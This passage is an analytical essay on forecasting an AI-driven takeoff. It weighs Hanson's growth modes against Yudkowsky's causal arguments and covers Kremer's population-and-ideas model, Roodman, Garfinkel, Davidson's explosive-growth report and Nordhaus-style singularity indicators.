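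The choice of curve matters even more. A plain sum of four exponentials has as many adjustable numbers as the CES version (eight) and fits nearly as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. In that version, industry doubles every 15 years and follows an extra mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret. Two of the speed-ups are only about 15-fold and 4-fold, and the next doubling time could be three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. Hanson's data are therefore compatible with a next mode that doubles the economy in two weeks or in four years.

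Even if we accept every number and agree that the next speed-up comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, we can infer little about that distribution from three observations. A fourth draw has only a one in two chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. If we leave out animal brains, which were never output, only two speed-ups remain, and a third has a one in three chance of falling between them.

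Hanson's estimate of the economy's next doubling time changed considerably as he revised the work. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a message to a mailing list in June 1998, gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000, in a later version of the same paper titled *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time in days. His IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, quoted in Econlib (2008), gives a speed-up of 60 to 250 times and a doubling time of a week to a month. But the article also puts the economy's current doubling time at about 15 years, and dividing that by 60 gives three months. The range of a week to a month makes sense only if the starting point is 6.3 years, a doubling time that industry had not yet reached.

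### Yudkowsky's objection

Hanson accepted that growth could be very fast (an economy that doubles every two weeks grows more than ten-million-fold in a year), but he doubted that one AI project could get far ahead of everybody else. In "Setting the Stage" he wrote that his largest disagreement with Yudkowsky was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put this chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

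Yudkowsky objects to the growth modes in a post called "The Weak Inside View", which distinguishes three situations. Engineers who understand every part of a system can calculate an outcome nobody has seen, such as the path of the first moon rocket. When a new case is of the same kind as many old ones, as with software projects that run late, the outside view does better than detailed planning. But when the causes have changed, he thinks the outside view fails too, and the best anyone can do is picture the causal process and draw loose, qualitative conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side. He calls this the *weak inside view*.

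Yudkowsky also offers a criterion for telling "surface" arguments from "deep" ones. An argument is suspect if it assumes that a pattern will continue after the lower-level causes of that pattern have changed. Moore's law, for example, describes the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which was the product of engineers' thinking. He was happy for anyone in 2008 to extend the trend to 2015, since the engineers would be much the same. He objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, as Ray Kurzweil did, because something quite different would then be designing the chips.

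Yudkowsky then asked Hanson why the transitions between growth modes occurred, why they were similar to each other, whether the same causes are still operating, and whether we can expect the next transition to be similar for the same reasons. Someone who doesn't know the answers can still extend the series, and Yudkowsky thought the result would be interesting, but he said that nobody should be surprised if it turned out wrong. House prices, for example, rose for years and then fell, without any great change in how the housing market works.

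Yudkowsky himself predicted that technology would advance faster if engineers thought a million times faster, but he gave no figure and didn't say what shape the curve would have. He also admitted that he found it hard to think of a historical case in which the two methods had clashed. Hanson replied that the series had a one-quarter to one-half chance of not continuing roughly as before, so he would be only mildly surprised if it didn't.

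There is a good answer to Yudkowsky that neither he nor Hanson developed. The causes of growth already changed two or three times in Hanson's series. Hunters spread into new land, farmers bred crops and animals, and industrial societies applied science, yet by Hanson's fit the speed-ups were similar each time. Perhaps the pattern survives the kind of change that worried Yudkowsky. But two or three ratios could easily be similar by chance, particularly with such uncertain data. AI would also change an important cause that stayed the same throughout the economic transitions, since people with much the same brains did all the work.

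### Hanson's reply

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", Hanson rejected the choice between surface analogies and causal models. He argued that all reasoning about a new thing uses abstractions, which keep some details and ignore the rest. In his view, the right abstractions depend on the purpose, so no feature is deep or shallow in itself. To work out how hard a hammer hits, for example, we need its length and the mass of its head, but not its colour. To decide whether it would look good on a wall, we need its colour and texture. Comparing the hammer with a mask because they have similar textures is a sensible way to judge it as decoration, but a superficial way to estimate the effort of carrying it.

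Yudkowsky's causal story is also an abstraction, and it might be a bad one. Someone who imagines engineers thinking a million times faster has chosen to focus on thinking speed and ignore the time it takes to run experiments, build factories and raise money.

Hanson argued that we should judge abstractions by how well they explain cases we already understand. Yudkowsky's scenario involves a system whose power depends mainly on its knowledge and whose growth speeds up because a feedback loop gets stronger. Economists have studied such systems for decades, and thousands of researchers have tested their concepts on real economies. For example, economists carefully distinguish changes that make an economy richer once from changes that make it grow faster from then on. Yudkowsky relied on a similar distinction between improving a product and improving the process of improvement, but he had developed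 his largely on his own. Hanson thought Yudkowsky should show that it could explain familiar cases before anyone applied it to superintelligence. He later added that new theories are very easy to invent, so the worst place to try one out is far from any data.

This argument is strong because it doesn't depend on the growth modes. A person could think the two-week doubling time worthless and still agree that an untested causal story deserves little confidence. Its weakness is that the decades of testing supported the general concepts of growth economics, whereas Hanson devised the sequence of modes himself. He wrote that, to his knowledge, no one had formally modelled history that way before.

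Hanson also offered the example of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart's team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, and demonstrated them to a thousand professionals in 1968. Although the project seemed an ideal setting for runaway improvement, its tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, and asked why a small team of AIs should be any different. Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a system's output becomes an input to the next round. He argued that a better AI design improves the designer itself, whereas a better mouse does little for the mind that designs the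 next mouse.

### The hemlock example

Yudkowsky replied the next day in "Whence Your Abstractions?". He accepted that everybody uses abstractions but asked where a given one comes from. We can group things because we noticed they are alike, or because we worked out how they behave.

We can predict in two ways that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to argue that he is human, and that humans who drink hemlock die. The other is to argue that hemlock contains coniine, that coniine disrupts the junction between nerves and muscles, and that Socrates has nerves and muscles of the relevant kind. Someone who had never seen a case of hemlock poisoning could make the second argument, as long as they knew how organic molecules behave.

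Yudkowsky thought that Hanson's hammer examples were all unlike his argument from growth modes, because they involve assessing the hammer directly, without inferring anything about it from a group of other objects. He said that putting human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI in one group and calling them all "singularities" was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He asked whether the group was anything more than a set of things that suddenly speed up growth. Hanson answered that it came from the economics of growth and was not an arbitrary list.

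The hemlock example is better than Yudkowsky made it look, and it also helps Hanson. The two arguments give the same answer for Socrates, and people knew that hemlock was deadly long before anyone had heard of coniine. The arguments differ when circumstances change. Coniine kills by paralysing the muscles we breathe with, so a patient on a ventilator can survive until the poison wears off. We can predict this from the chemistry but not from the rule that people who drink hemlock die, so only the chemical argument passes the Intervention test.

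But the chemistry is reliable because chemists have tested it on a vast number of other molecules. Yudkowsky had no comparable evidence about minds. He could name parts of the process, such as thinking speed, brain size and the quality of the design, but nobody had measured how much a change in any of them would speed up research. Hanson also had nothing like a long record of people who had drunk hemlock. He had two or three past transitions, which had different causes but rather similar results.

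### No single growth rule

Five years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to strengthen the causal side of the argument. He first asked whether existing observations bear on how much improvement we get from putting more thought or computing power into a problem. He found a good deal of evidence, and it points in different directions.

| Process | What went in | What came out |
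|---|---|---|
| A fixed chess program | Exponentially more computing power | Steady, roughly linear gains in rating |
| Chip making at Intel | Exponentially more researchers and money | Computing power that grew exponentially, and faster than the spending |
| The world economy | A growing population and reinvested output | Roughly exponential output, growing faster than population |
| Science | Exponentially more papers, doubling about every 27 years | On a cynical reading, about the same progress each year |
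| Book writing in Europe | The printing press | A surge that was faster than exponential |

Even one field can have more than one curve. The first row covers adding hardware to an unchanged chess program, but programmers also improved the programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on a computer roughly a fifth as fast.

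Yudkowsky rejected picking the row that resembles one's own view of AI and calling it the natural precedent. He also rejected treating the rows as votes, as if AI's growth curve would be drawn from them at random. The rows are all true, but they describe different inputs to different processes, so no single rule covers them. A good theory of self-improvement has to be consistent with all of them. He proposed looking for *microfoundations*, an economist's term for the behaviour underneath an overall trend, and took the Lucas critique as his model. For chess, this would mean a theory of how playing strength depends on computing power and on the hours people spend improving the program.

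He was describing a research programme more than a result. Applying the list to AI requires saying which of these inputs AI would increase and by how much. Yudkowsky argued that faster, larger or better-designed minds would achieve more than a greater number of ordinary minds. Hanson had modelled an economy of *emulations*, software copies of scanned human brains, in which the number of workers can grow as fast as people can build computers. Yudkowsky thought this model left out the most powerful kinds of improvement, and that its doubling times were therefore too long. Hanson replied that every model leaves things out, and that leaving out a factor doesn't mean the modeller thinks it is negligible.

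Yudkowsky calls the habit of choosing a favourite precedent *reference class tennis*. Hanson classed AI with farming and industry, and Kurzweil classed it with Moore's law. An online commenter classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of 0%, and accused anyone who disagreed of taking an inside view. Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life if he had to pick a class. The dispute can go on indefinitely because the outside view includes no rule for choosing the class, and whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it was just like their precedent.

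People also disagree about causal models, but Yudkowsky argues that they can make progress on these disagreements by breaking each causal story into smaller claims and checking them. When everyone has a different "obvious" reference class, he takes this as a warning sign that the new case may be further from all the old cases than the old cases are from each other. He grants that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and can go badly wrong.

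Hanson had given Yudkowsky some reason for irritation. In his original post on the growth modes, he told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next jump as an exception. Yudkowsky took this as an attempt to end the discussion. Hanson said that was unfair because he had kept discussing the details for months, and that inside and outside views differed only in degree. He had indeed kept arguing, but in the original post he treated any causal objection as a sign of bias before hearing it.

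### Is AI different?

In 2026, a critic of arguments for AI risk raised a sharper version of Hanson's worry about excuses. He complained that these arguments all depend on the premise that AI is different. If someone points out that past technologies spread slowly, or that past predictions of catastrophe failed, the reply is that those technologies were not intelligent. If someone names an obstacle, the reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round it. The future system is described so loosely that it can differ from any precedent in whatever way the argument requires. Evidence from present-day AI can't refute the claim, because the claim is about something more capable. The critic argued that a belief no observation could change isn't worth much. He added that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so armchair predictions about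 an unprecedented machine should do far worse.

The complaint is fair against anyone who says "AI is different" without explaining how, but some differences are real. Electricity, television and the internet had no obvious way to do most mental work, and AI does. Their record is therefore much more useful for guessing how quickly companies will adopt AI than for guessing whether AI will be able to do nearly all mental work.

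So the best reply is to name the difference and say which precedents it affects. For takeoff, the relevant difference is that AI can do AI research. This weakens any precedent in which people did all the research, including most of the record of technological progress, but not precedents about how long it takes to build a power station or change a law. Naming the difference also makes the claim testable. If AI came to do most of the research at a leading company and progress there got no faster, people who expect an intelligence explosion would have to explain why. The claim that "AI is just another technology" needs to be made specific too, because it fits almost any outcome if nobody says what would count against it.

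### The growth modes and the causal account under the five tests

Hanson offers more on the Cause test than Yudkowsky's questions suggest. In the original paper he proposed that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. In the 2008 article he described two opposing forces: innovators use up the easy ideas, while a larger economy can explore more ideas. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* lists a 1998 essay in which he explained slow and fast growth by the supply of investment capital and the demand for it. Any of these might produce a jump, but none explains why each jump should be 150 times or so, which the forecast depends on. His model of emulations does name a process that would operate in AI, the rapid copying of workers, but it would work just as well if the hunting and farming modes had never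 existed, so the series of growth modes still fails the test.

Yudkowsky's account does better, because human thought does produce technology and AI systems now do some of that thinking. But when he wrote, there was no evidence that AI could improve AI research at all, and METR's later estimates at Anthropic are the first serious measurements of how strong the effect is. His argument deserves partial credit because it has established half of the process.

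The Intervention test distinguishes them most clearly. The table of growth modes only records past jumps, so we can't use it to work out what a cap on computing power would do. With the size-threshold theory, Hanson could at least say that a smaller world economy would take longer to reach its next growth mode, but nobody knows where the threshold is. Yudkowsky can say that progress would speed up or slow down with the speed of the researchers, but not by how much, and the amount determines whether takeoff lasts weeks or decades.

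Hanson also looked for something that was already growing at the industrial rate before industry took over. He found that the number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. He suggested, "only weakly", that networks of specialists were what made industry different. The idea is attractive, but a match was easy to find, because he was looking for any doubling time between 6 and 15 years and similar measures grew at different rates. Important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10. Yudkowsky's list of processes does not depend on any theory of AI, but he chose the items himself rather than deriving them from a model. He said that readers could take the list either way.

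Hanson ran a version of the Forecast test on his curves. Based only on data up to 1900, the plain sum of exponentials gives a 35-fold rise in world output by 2000, and the CES version gives a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold. Extending the growth rate of the 25 years before 1900, on De Long's figures, gives about a 14-fold rise, so both curves came closer than simple extrapolation. But Hanson already knew how nearly all of the twentieth century had gone when he chose these kinds of curve, so this is a weaker test than a real forecast.

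In his 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the economy was slowly approaching a doubling time of about six years. In the CES formula, when the two modes contribute equally, the total grows at the average of their two rates. A doubling time of 6.3 years is growth of about 11% a year, and farming's rate is close to zero, so in 2020 the world economy should have been growing at about 5.5% a year and getting faster. In the 2010s it grew at about 3.5% a year, more slowly than in the decades after the Second World War. The version Hanson preferred, which he used to get his two-week doubling time, has matched actual growth poorly so far.

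Yudkowsky made fewer checkable predictions than Hanson. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce quantitative ones. He summarised his thesis to Hanson by saying that the curve for a self-improving AI would be flat below a certain threshold and explosive above it. Unless we know where the threshold is, we can't count slow progress against him, because he can always say that AI hasn't reached it yet. Both men also misjudged how AI would be built. They expected it to come either from code written by hand, which Yudkowsky thought more likely, or from scanned brains, which Hanson thought more likely. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data.

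Hanson expected fast growth to run into physical constraints within a few decades. Even a mode with a doubling time of two years would complete twenty doublings, more than any mode so far, in forty years. Yudkowsky also allowed that progress might shoot up to the limits of physics and stop. These limits apply to how far growth can go, but neither man could say what would stop a takeoff from starting. That depends on what drove the earlier accelerations and how strongly. One candidate is that more people have more ideas. Economists can measure this cause, and it leads to reading the same history as one continuous acceleration with no separate modes.

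## Ten thousand years of accelerating population and output

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a hyperbola to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. On 13 November 2026 the bottom of the fraction reaches zero and the population goes to infinity. The three authors gave a margin of about five and a half years either way. They were at least half joking, but the formula fit well, with a typical error of 7% over nearly two thousand years.

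For 1975, with 51.87 years remaining, the formula divides 179 billion by 51.87 raised to the power 0.99, which is 49.9, and gives 3.6 billion people. For 2020, with only 6.87 years remaining, it gives 26.6 billion. The table also includes a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the population keeps growing from its 1960 level at the 1950s rate of 1.8% a year.

| Year | Hyperbola (billions) | Constant 1950s growth rate (billions) | Actual (billions) |
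|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 10.2 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years, the world had slightly more people than the hyperbola predicted. Umpleby's 1987 note in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, this was still true in 1994, halfway to the date. The curve then rose much more steeply than the population. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence to around 2000. The constant growth rate did better in every row, so the hyperbola fails the Forecast test.

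The authors did have a cause in mind. Animals compete for limited food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they become crowded. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger coalition might play better. But the authors had no measurements of this effect. They assumed that the growth rate rises with some power of the population and estimated that power from the data, which didn't determine it very precisely. *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a curve with doomsday in 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

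### More people, more ideas

Economists later gave a better explanation of why growth might rise with population. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, started from the fact that inventing something costs the same whether ten people use it or ten million.

1. *People to ideas.* Each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, so twice as many people produce twice as many inventions.
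2. *Ideas to output.* An invention such as the plough lets people get more food from the same land.
3. *Output to people.* With more food the population grows, until the extra mouths have brought income per head back to its old level.

The larger population then invents faster, and the cycle starts again.

Suppose landowners receive a third of output, which Kremer considers a generous estimate. With the amount of land fixed, output is *A* × *p*^(2/3), where *A* is the level of technology and *p* is population, and income per head is *A* / *p*^(1/3). If income per head always returns to the same level, *p* must grow in proportion to *A*³, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Technology grows at the rate *c* × *p*, where *c* is the research productivity of one person, so population grows at the rate 3*c* × *p*. A population twice as large therefore grows twice as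 fast in percentage terms, which produces a hyperbola.

Kremer fitted this relation to population estimates from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year. In 1800, for instance, the population was 900 million, which implies growth of 0.47% a year. The actual rate over the next fifty years was 0.58%.

The third link has independent support from historians of England, who have found that births rose and deaths fell when incomes rose in the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries. The first link is harder to check. India and China had huge populations but did not lead the world in invention in modern times, and Zaire had more people than Belgium but was far poorer. Kremer answers that Belgians use technology from everywhere, so the relevant population is everyone who can exchange ideas, and the number of Belgians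 hardly matters.

A curve through world totals can't confirm that answer, because population, technology and the date have all risen together. Kremer describes a rival model in which population has no effect on invention and technology grows only from existing technology. With the right exponent, it fits most of history equally well. He rejects it partly because it would have made technology grow eight times as fast after each doubling, and nothing like that happened in the twentieth century. Comparing places gives a stronger reason to reject it.

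### Regions cut off by the rising sea

Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted, and over the next few thousand years the sea flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another until about 1500. If Kremer is right, the region with the most land, and hence the most people at the start, should have made the most technological progress. There would be no reason to expect land area and technology to be correlated if population didn't matter.

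In 1500, the regions ranked in technology as his model implies. The Old World was first. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, where people lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmania was fourth, with no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles. The last people on Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The chance of getting this order by luck is 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, and 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

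Kremer also calculated how densely populated each region should have been under his model. For simplicity, he assumed that the regions all lost contact with one another in 10,000 BC, started with the world average of 0.031 people per square kilometre, and had land of equal quality. He set the strength of the feedback to match the Old World's actual density, so only the other three rows test the model.

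| Region | Land (million km²) | Predicted people per km² in 1500 | Estimated actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 (fitted) | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.056 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.034 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

The model fits the general pattern. Under hyperbolic growth, small populations barely grow for thousands of years while a large one grows faster and faster. Australia has over a hundred times Tasmania's land but about the same population density, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's land and more than 150 times its density.

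The prediction for the Americas is about six times too low. The feedback Kremer needed for the Old World is also about six times stronger than the one he estimated from world population. He can raise the American prediction to 0.2 by starting with a world population of ten million instead of four million and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. Both changes are defensible, but he made them after seeing that the original prediction was too low.

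Even so, this is much better evidence than another good fit to the world total. The rising sea was close to what Woodward calls an intervention, because it changed how many people could share ideas, and did so for reasons unrelated to how inventive they were. Kremer also compares all the regions at the same date, about 1500, so a model in which technology simply improves with time can't explain the differences between them. Kremer's argument passes the Intervention test at least roughly, and the regional densities also count towards Other evidence because he didn't use them to fit the world series.

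The experiment has a flaw, though, because a bigger landmass has more wild plants and animals worth domesticating as well as more people. The geographer Jared Diamond later used this difference to explain much of Eurasia's lead. Some of the effect of land could therefore be independent of population. Tasmania is harder to explain that way, because its people lost skills they once had, such as making bone tools. A small, isolated population may have too few experts to pass on every craft. Five regions are too few to separate the two explanations cleanly.

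### How strongly growth depends on size

Kremer's simple model makes the growth rate exactly proportional to population. We can leave the strength of the dependence open by writing

g = s × y^B

where *g* is the growth rate, *y* is the size of the population or economy and *s* is a constant. The value of *B* determines the kind of growth. In the table, the first doubling takes 100 years in each case.

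| B | Effect of doubling the size on the growth rate | Second doubling takes | Curve reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (exponential growth) | 100 years | never |
| 0.55 | 46% higher | 68 years | about 316 years |
| 1 | 100% higher | 50 years | 200 years |

When *B* is between 0 and 1, the growth rate rises less than proportionally with size, but any value above 0 still leads to infinite size in finite time.

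David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated *B* at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error. Roodman built chance into the growth process, so that a plague or a lucky century changes the size from which later growth starts. In his fitted model, output has an even chance of reaching infinity by 2047. He read this as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could shoot up or collapse, rather than as a literal forecast.

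Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, disputed the whole approach in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), arguing that the early figures are too poor to reveal the shape of the curve. Researchers commonly estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people inhabited by the population densities of modern hunter-gatherers. With that method, the estimated world population grows when people settle new continents, whether or not they invent anything.

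The output figures are even weaker. According to Hanson, De Long filled a gap in the record by using a relation between income per head and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950, so the earlier incomes in his series are partly derived from population growth. The different series aren't independent either. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Angus Maddison's well-known estimates for the years before 1500 rely heavily on the same population atlas that Kremer used, and De Long took his population figures from Kremer. Several series may therefore show the same curve because they share the same guesses.

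Garfinkel thought the past might consist of a few separate accelerations. Radiocarbon dates suggest that population growth rose distinctly in one region after another as farming arrived. The alternative he found most likely was that growth was uneven within each era and stayed under a rough ceiling, which farming and then industry raised. On this view, Kremer's regression shows only that growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already known. Yakovenko's later paper, *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, lends Garfinkel some support. In its refit, which uses data from 10,000 BC to 2023, population grows exponentially at first and doesn't become hyperbolic until about 1700.

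Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against *B* = 1, when the important question is whether *B* is above 0. He also defended Kremer's statistics. If a curve has the wrong shape, the data stay on one side of it for long stretches, and Kremer had checked for such patterns. Roodman thought critics who say one shape fits "better" should also model chance events, since otherwise any curve fits if its errors are allowed to be large enough.

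But Roodman conceded that the apparent jumps did not look like random variation around a smooth acceleration. He had tested this with his own model, which, when fitted to data up to 1700, gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as it actually was in 1820. He found separate accelerations quite plausible and wasn't sure that they made an explosion less likely, since Hanson's version of that history also ends in a very fast new growth mode. But he still lacked a simple theory that produces jumps. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who took part in the discussion, added that historians have so many explanations for the industrial revolution that it starts to look gradual again.

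Garfinkel has the better argument about the shape of the curve, so the 0.55 figure and the 2047 date deserve little weight. His doubts weaken the case for Kremer's mechanism less, because the regional comparison depends on which regions were ahead in 1500 and hardly at all on how many people were alive in 5000 BC.

### Why the acceleration ended

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, had fallen to 1.8% by the 1980s, and is now below 0.9%. Extending Kremer's fitted line to today's population gives a growth rate of more than 4%.

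The hyperbola did not predict this slowdown. In 1987 the population was still above the curve, as the note in *Science* pointed out, but it was growing more slowly than the roughly 2.5% a year the formula required by then. Population totals alone would have suggested that doomsday was on schedule, even though birth data already showed that people were having too few children to sustain the required growth.

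The change came in Kremer's third link, from output to people. For most of history, extra output increased the population quickly enough to keep incomes low. But populations can only grow so fast, and as technology improved faster, output growth overtook population growth and incomes rose. Richer families raise more surviving children when incomes are low, but they usually have fewer when incomes are high, because parents' time is worth more, especially once women can earn good wages, and because parents spend more on educating each child. This shift from large families to small ones, called the *demographic transition*, cut the third link and left the other two in place.

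In the fuller version of Kremer's model, which includes this response, population growth speeds up for thousands of years and then declines. He published it after the decline had begun, so it isn't a successful forecast. It still counts on the Limits test, because the link depends on richer people having more surviving children, and anyone can check country by country whether they still do. The hyperbola has no part representing parents or children, so its users couldn't have known what to check.

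The loss of this link also affects how fast we should expect the economy to grow. If new ideas get harder to find, as Thorstad argues, steady progress needs a growing number of researchers. Kremer gives one set of values, consistent with both ancient and modern data, in which population growth of 1% a year sustains technological growth of 2%. If population growth halves, technological growth eventually does too. Rich countries have delayed this slowdown by moving a larger share of their people into research, but that share can't rise forever.

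### AI as a replacement for people

Although richer societies no longer produce more people, they could produce more computers. If AI systems could do the work of people, including research, higher output would again lead to more workers and more ideas, which would raise output further. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), another Open Philanthropy report, Tom Davidson asked whether this could bring "explosive growth", which he defined as growth in world output of at least 30% a year. At that rate output doubles every 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

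An imaginary economy in which machines do all the work shows why replacing labour matters so much. Each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, people invest a fifth of output in new machines, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 10% and shrinks by 5%, so the economy grows at 5% a year. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 15%. If a dollar's worth of machines produces $1.75 a year, growth reaches 30%. Today's economy doesn't behave like this, because adding machines without adding workers soon brings diminishing returns.

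Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and he discussed several objections. One is that growth at the technological frontier has been steady for about 150 years, through electrification and the computer, even though machines took over a great deal of work in that time. A defender can reply that people still did the research and much of everything else, so economies couldn't turn higher output into more researchers. That is a specific difference between past automation and the AI case, but it also means that history contains no example of the process Davidson describes.

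Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. This matters less than it seems, because the same was presumably true for our ancestors. In a version of Kremer's model where each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, population growth still accelerates, in proportion to roughly the two-thirds power of population. The growing difficulty of finding ideas weakens the loop, but stops it only if it outweighs the growth in the number of researchers.

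The most serious objection concerns work that AI can't do. Suppose an economy needs many tasks in fixed proportions and AI takes over 90% of them at no cost. Everyone moves to the remaining 10%, and output rises tenfold, then stops rising until more tasks are automated. If this took ten years, growth would average about 26% a year, which is very fast but still short of Davidson's threshold. For runaway growth, either automation must continue until almost no essential work is left for people, or the economy must manage with less of whatever AI can't provide. The time needed to run experiments and build power stations could slow the loop in the same way.

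Growth in the number of people producing ideas may also explain only part of the historical acceleration. In a simulation by the economist Charles Jones, the number of new ideas a year rises 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. Larger population accounts for a factor of 108, the contribution of old ideas to new ones for a factor of 4, and better rewards for inventors, through stronger property rights, for a factor of 245. If that is roughly right, the historical acceleration overstates what a larger workforce would achieve by itself, because improvements in property rights won't multiply the number of new ideas by 245 again.

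### Looking for an approaching singularity

Economists have long asked how easily capital can replace labour, which is something we can measure. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, called capital and labour *gross substitutes* if, as machines get cheaper, firms switch to them so heavily that machines take a larger share of total spending. If they are, rapid progress in computing eventually speeds up growth across the whole economy. Otherwise, spending shifts towards whatever machines can't do, and progress in computing matters less and less. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, describes one of his simulations, in which technology makes capital more effective at a constant 10% a year and the economy's growth still accelerates, because capital takes over a larger share of production.

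Nordhaus defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year, and looked for signs of its approach in American data.

| If a singularity were approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending would shift to industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth would accelerate | 1.3% a year on average over 1949–2014, with no upturn | Negative |
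| Capital's share of income would rise | Up about half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods would get cheaper faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year after 2000 | Negative |
| Capital would rise relative to output | Fell slightly | Negative |
| Information technology would make up more of all capital | Software rose from nothing in 1960 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
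| Wage growth would accelerate | Slower after 2000 than before | Negative |

Even the two positive results put rapid growth many decades away. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth reaches 20% once capital receives about 80% of all income, which would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years, if the trend since 2000 continued. Information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity was not near. His 2021 version uses a slightly different set of six tests, and two are again weakly positive.

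A commenter in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objected that Nordhaus relies on a fairly small amount of short-term data and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. The assumptions do matter. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models growth that runs away without Nordhaus's assumption of gross substitutes, because machines generate data, data improve automation, and better automation makes it worth building more machines. Runaway growth in this model requires both data and machines.

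Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates the exercise every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's six later tests and adds others, including interest rates and electricity generation. It drops the ratio of capital to output because a singularity could move it either way. The ratio might rise if companies buy machines well before those machines produce much, but it should eventually fall in an economy that runs on machines alone, as each machine produces more. Nordhaus's negative result on this test was therefore not clear evidence against a singularity.

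On 1 July 2026, two of the lab's twelve indicators showed strong evidence of a transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both were already rising before 2019, but the lab counts a continuing rise as evidence because it compares each indicator with its 2010 level rather than its earlier trend. Output and productivity, which a transformation must eventually change, were neutral.

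This is in tension with a claim by the lab's director, Erik Brynjolfsson. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that he thought American productivity was taking off after its growth had doubled in 2025. One year of such growth is well within the historical range, and by July the lab's indicator of labour productivity still showed no break.

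Investment gives an earlier signal, but it reflects what firms believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and may spend about twice that in 2026. They calculate that spending on this scale makes sense if the firms expect a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7.

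It does show one of Davidson's links starting to form, since companies are spending enormous sums on computing power. His argument therefore partly passes the Cause test. AI systems already do some research, but nobody has shown that they can replace people across the economy, and the loop needs something close to that. His argument does better on the Intervention test. If governments capped the supply of computing power, companies could no longer use output to buy more AI workers, and the acceleration should fade, much as it did when richer parents had fewer children. Kremer's regions provide only indirect support on the Other evidence test, because they support the idea that more minds produce more inventions, but those minds were human. Davidson's objectors have also identified the main limit, which is the work that remains for people.

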